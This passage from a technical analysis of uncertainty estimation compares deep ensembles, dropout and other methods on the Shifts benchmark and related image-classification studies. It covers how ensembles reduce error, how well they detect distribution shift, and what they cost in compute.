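Even this ceiling is usually out of reach, because errors depend partly on chance. Suppose a model's temperature errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 degree for half the forecasts and 3 degrees for the other half. Ordering the forecasts by these standard deviations would give a saving of 40%. Ordering them by their actual errors would give 75%, but nobody can do that before the temperatures are known. The published scores therefore don't show whether the savings of 33% to 37% on temperature are close to the best attainable.

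Comparisons within a task are safer, since the models face the same data and mostly the same noise.

### Ensembles help most when the single model ranks its errors badly

Among the models in the table above, ensembling improved R-AUC most for the CatBoost temperature model and the physics model of the ship. Both had nearly useless uncertainty scores on their own. Their ensembles had about the same savings as other ensembles on the same data, 33% against 37% for temperature and 27% against 28% to 29% for ship power.

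The share of the gain that comes from better accuracy differs accordingly. Better accuracy explains about a tenth of the fall in R-AUC for the physics model, a third for CatBoost and two-fifths for the plain ship network. It explains almost four-fifths for the FT-Transformer, because a single FT-Transformer already ranked its temperature errors well. In translation it explains nearly all of the fall, which was small.

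CatBoost's failure is specific to temperature, where each model has to predict a variance as well as a mean. On precipitation, a classification task, a single CatBoost model has a saving of 19%, and the ensemble adds only four points. A classifier's uncertainty comes directly from its class probabilities, while a separately predicted variance is easy to overfit. Anyone who uses a regression model that predicts its own variance should check on held-out data whether larger predicted variances go with larger errors. If they don't, an ensemble is a simple fix.

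The flow model in the motion task is the clearest exception, since an ensemble of five networks had a slightly higher average cNLL than a single network and ranked its errors slightly worse. Averaging over networks is guaranteed to help only for certain kinds of error, which do not include cNLL computed after selecting five of fifty trajectories.

### What disagreement between members does for accuracy

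For squared error, the effect of averaging can be calculated exactly. Let member $m$ predict $\mu_m$, let $\bar\mu$ be the average prediction and let $y$ be the true value. Then

$$(\bar\mu-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. If two members predict 10 and 14 degrees and the true temperature is 11, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The variance of their predictions is 4, so the average prediction of 12 has a squared error of 5 − 4 = 1.

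The members' disagreement, which the Shifts papers don't report, can therefore be calculated from the published errors. The variance of the CatBoost models' temperature forecasts averages about 0.25 on in-domain data and 1.14 on shifted data, roughly four and a half times as much. For the FT-Transformers it slightly more than doubles, from 0.34 to 0.74. This fits the shift-detection results, where the variance of the means had an ROC-AUC of 78% for CatBoost and 69% for the FT-Transformers.

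Averaging an ensemble's predictions removes only the part of the error on which its members disagree. On shifted data, that part is 17% of the average squared error for CatBoost, 13% for the FT-Transformers and 6% for the plain ship networks. All ten ship networks share the other 94%, which comes from noise, missing inputs or patterns that every network learned in the same way. Adding more copies of the same network would not reduce this shared error.

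By the same reasoning, an ensemble of $M$ members that differ only by random seed gets on average $1-1/M$ of the reduction in squared error that an infinitely large one would. That is 50% with two members, 67% with three, 80% with five and 90% with ten. For the CatBoost models, the formula implies an RMSE of 2.04 with three members, compared with 2.16 for one and 2.00 for the ten actually used. The motion baseline uses a different error measure but levelled off similarly, with an R-AUC of 12.91 for one cloning network, 10.73 for three and 10.57 for five.

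Small ensembles are worse at measuring disagreement than at reducing error. If the predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three members has a standard error as large as the true variance. With ten members, it is still 47% of the true variance.

### Do ensembles make a model more robust?

Disagreement explains why an ensemble is more accurate than its members. It is also claimed to give ensembles a protection under shift that a single network cannot have. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this claim in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, using image classification networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their shifted test sets included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, images from another source, and images with artificial blur or fog.

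They first split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction is then exactly the average uncertainty of the members plus the variance among their predictions. For two classifiers that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the averaged prediction has uncertainty 0.5. Each member has uncertainty 0.18, and the remaining 0.32 is the variance due to their disagreement.

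Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but they were also individually more uncertain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same on familiar and shifted images. The differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The extra disagreement on shifted images therefore added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

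They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of about the same accuracy. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the class probabilities) of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a shifted set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. This was about as high as the correlation between two ensembles of matched performance.

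In their last experiment, they plotted error on familiar images against error on shifted images for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Single networks with lower error on familiar images also had lower error on shifted images, and their points lay close to a line. A method adds robustness only if its points lie off that line. Ensembles fell on the line, whether they combined copies of one network, different architectures or runs with dropout.

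Shifts has too few models for such a plot, but a cruder alternative is to check whether the ensemble loses a smaller share of its performance than a single model.

| Task, model and measure | Loss under shift, single model | Loss under shift, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, CatBoost (RMSE) | 63% | 56% |
| Temperature, FT-Transformer (RMSE) | 48% | 48% |
| Translation, Transformer (BLEU) | 29% | 28% |
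| Motion, behavioural cloning (cNLL) | 64% | 64% |
| Motion, flow (cNLL) | 50% | 54% |
| Lesions, UNET (normalized Dice) | 17% | 16% |
| Lesions, UNETR (normalized Dice) | 18% | 17% |
| Ship power, plain (RMSE) | 53% | 53% |
| Ship power, physics (RMSE) | 69% | 68% |

For nearly all the neural networks, ensembling changed the relative loss by at most one percentage point. It improved performance about as much on shifted data as on familiar data. These results, on tables, text, traffic and brain scans, agree with those of the image experiments.

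CatBoost is the only model whose relative loss clearly shrank. Abe and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to boosted trees. They suspected that the results depend on networks that can fit the training data completely.

On shifted data, switching from CatBoost to FT-Transformer reduced temperature forecast error about as much as ensembling CatBoost did. A single FT-Transformer beat a single CatBoost model by 0.20 degrees, and an ensemble of ten CatBoost models beat a single one by 0.23.

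Abe and colleagues still call ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, and concede that training a single network to match one is not always easy. Shifts includes no single network of the same total size as an ensemble, so its results don't show whether one would do as well. On the ship data, a larger network might even do worse, as it did in the experiments by Hao and colleagues.

### Scores for errors and scores for shift

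Where researchers have compared several uncertainty scores on both finding errors and detecting shift, the best score for one was usually not the best for the other. In the weather task, total uncertainty was best at finding errors (F1-AUC) and knowledge uncertainty was best at detecting shift (ROC-AUC), for both trees and neural networks. In the motion task, Wiederer and colleagues found that error regression was best at finding errors, while the density of a network's internal features was best at detecting shift.

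The exception is the CatBoost temperature ensemble on the development data, where EPKL had the best ROC-AUC and, by Lakara and colleagues' calculations, also the best R-AUC.

More seriously, the scores for data and knowledge uncertainty may measure nearly the same thing. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They started each ImageNet method from the same pretrained network, tuned it separately and ran it with five seeds.

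Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, produce a spread of predictions that the formula for mutual information can split into data and knowledge uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less.

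The lesion task fits this pattern, since six different scores for the same UNET ensemble gave nearly identical results. The CatBoost results do not fit it, because EPKL detected the temperature shift far better than total variance did. Those two scores must therefore rank the data quite differently. For the FT-Transformer, the gap was small. Splitting uncertainty into two kinds may work better for boosted trees than for neural networks, though one dataset is weak evidence.

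Mucsányi and colleagues also compared how well different methods separate right from wrong answers. Most scored within 0.014 ROC-AUC of an ordinary single network, and newer methods did no better than ensembles or dropout. Two "evidential" methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better, but they were less accurate and lost their advantage when compared at similar accuracy. R-AUC was designed to expose this trade-off between accuracy and error detection.

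A method based on the Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same strength. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption became one step stronger. It was also useless for telling right from wrong answers on familiar images. Shifts would rule out such tuning because the benchmark does not let models learn from shifted examples.

The comparison of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet supports the argument behind Shifts that results on small images don't carry over. On nine of 13 evaluation tasks, the methods' rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. As corruption increased, uncertainty scores on ImageNet still separated right from wrong answers almost equally well, even when accuracy had fallen below 25%, while on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell.

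The Shifts baselines mostly resemble the ImageNet case. The cloning ensemble's saving is 68% on in-domain scenes and 65% on scenes from new cities. The plain ship ensemble is closer to the CIFAR-10 case, with a saving of 44% on in-domain records and 25% on shifted ones. ImageNet's corruptions are visible in the image, but much of the shift in the ship data probably comes from conditions that the model's inputs don't record, so an uncertainty score can hardly reflect it.

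### Better networks against more networks

An ensemble takes several times as much compute as one of its networks, so the fair comparison is with the best single network a developer could train instead. The Shifts baselines allow four such comparisons.

| Task | Ensemble | R-AUC | One trained network | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Ten CatBoost models | 1.335 | FT-Transformer with Monte Carlo dropout | 1.321 |
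| Motion | Five cloning networks | 10.57 | Cloning network with dropout | 10.22 |
| Lesions at Lausanne | Five UNETs | 7.40 | UNETR | 6.47 |
| Ship power | Ten plain networks | 9.52 | Variational network, run ten times | 9.57 |

In each case, one well-chosen network matches or beats an ensemble of another. Likewise, in translation, switching to the pretrained mBART raised BLEU on Reddit comments by about five times as much as ensembling did.

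Ensembling the better network usually improves results further. With a deep ensemble, the R-AUC of the FT-Transformer falls to 1.168 and that of the UNETR to 2.88. The R-AUC of the cloning network with dropout falls to 9.39 with three members and a more cautious way of combining them. It therefore makes sense for developers to choose the network first, then ensemble it if resources allow.

The 2021 and 2022 winners used different uncertainty methods. Bondarenko won the weather track with 20 networks, SBTeam won the motion track with a single network, and IBM Research won the ship track with a separate ensemble for each band of wind speed. All three changed how the networks learned the task instead of only computing a new score from the baseline's outputs.

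The two 2021 winners also trained on losses closely related to the scored quantities. Bondarenko also gave each network its own split of the training data, balanced by coarse temperature class. This can make the ensemble members more diverse, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

### Cheaper substitutes

Monte Carlo dropout saves training time, but its results on Shifts are mixed. It improved accuracy and R-AUC for the FT-Transformer. In the lesion task it improved R-AUC but made the segmentations worse at the two shifted sites and on the in-domain evaluation scans. On the in-domain development scans, however, normalized Dice rose from 59.7 to 60.7, so a team that checked only those scans would have missed the worse segmentations elsewhere.

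Malinin and colleagues argue that dropout is not simply a deep ensemble that needs less compute, because earlier research found that networks trained from different seeds reach quite different solutions, while dropout explores variations around one solution. They therefore also tested ensembles in which each network uses dropout. In the motion task, this lowered the R-AUC of five cloning networks only from 10.57 to 10.41.

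Error regression, in which a single network learns to predict its own error, takes almost no extra computation to run. On the motion task, it found errors very well but barely detected new cities, so Wiederer and colleagues paired it with a density score. Together, the two methods added only 5% to the running time. Whether error regression would work as well on the other Shifts tasks is unknown.

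Another option is to train an ensemble and then train a single network to reproduce the spread of its predictions, as Fathullah and colleagues did for translation. Developers still train several models but run only one afterwards, which suits a service that answers millions of requests.

A shallow ensemble saves even more, because its members share one network body and differ only in their output layers. In the ImageNet experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, it detected corrupted images better than any other method that produces a spread of predictions, including the deep ensemble. That result used the best of 14 ways of turning the spread into a score. With the theoretically motivated split into data and knowledge uncertainty, the shallow ensemble did no better than an ordinary network. Nobody seems to have tried shallow ensembles on Shifts.

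The ensembles that Lawal and colleagues tested on engineering data ranked their errors correctly but underestimated their size. An operator who only needs to pick out doubtful predictions can use an ensemble, or a score that takes less computation, as it is. To set a fuel reserve or a safety distance, the operator also needs to know the size of the likely error, which would require some measured errors from the new conditions.
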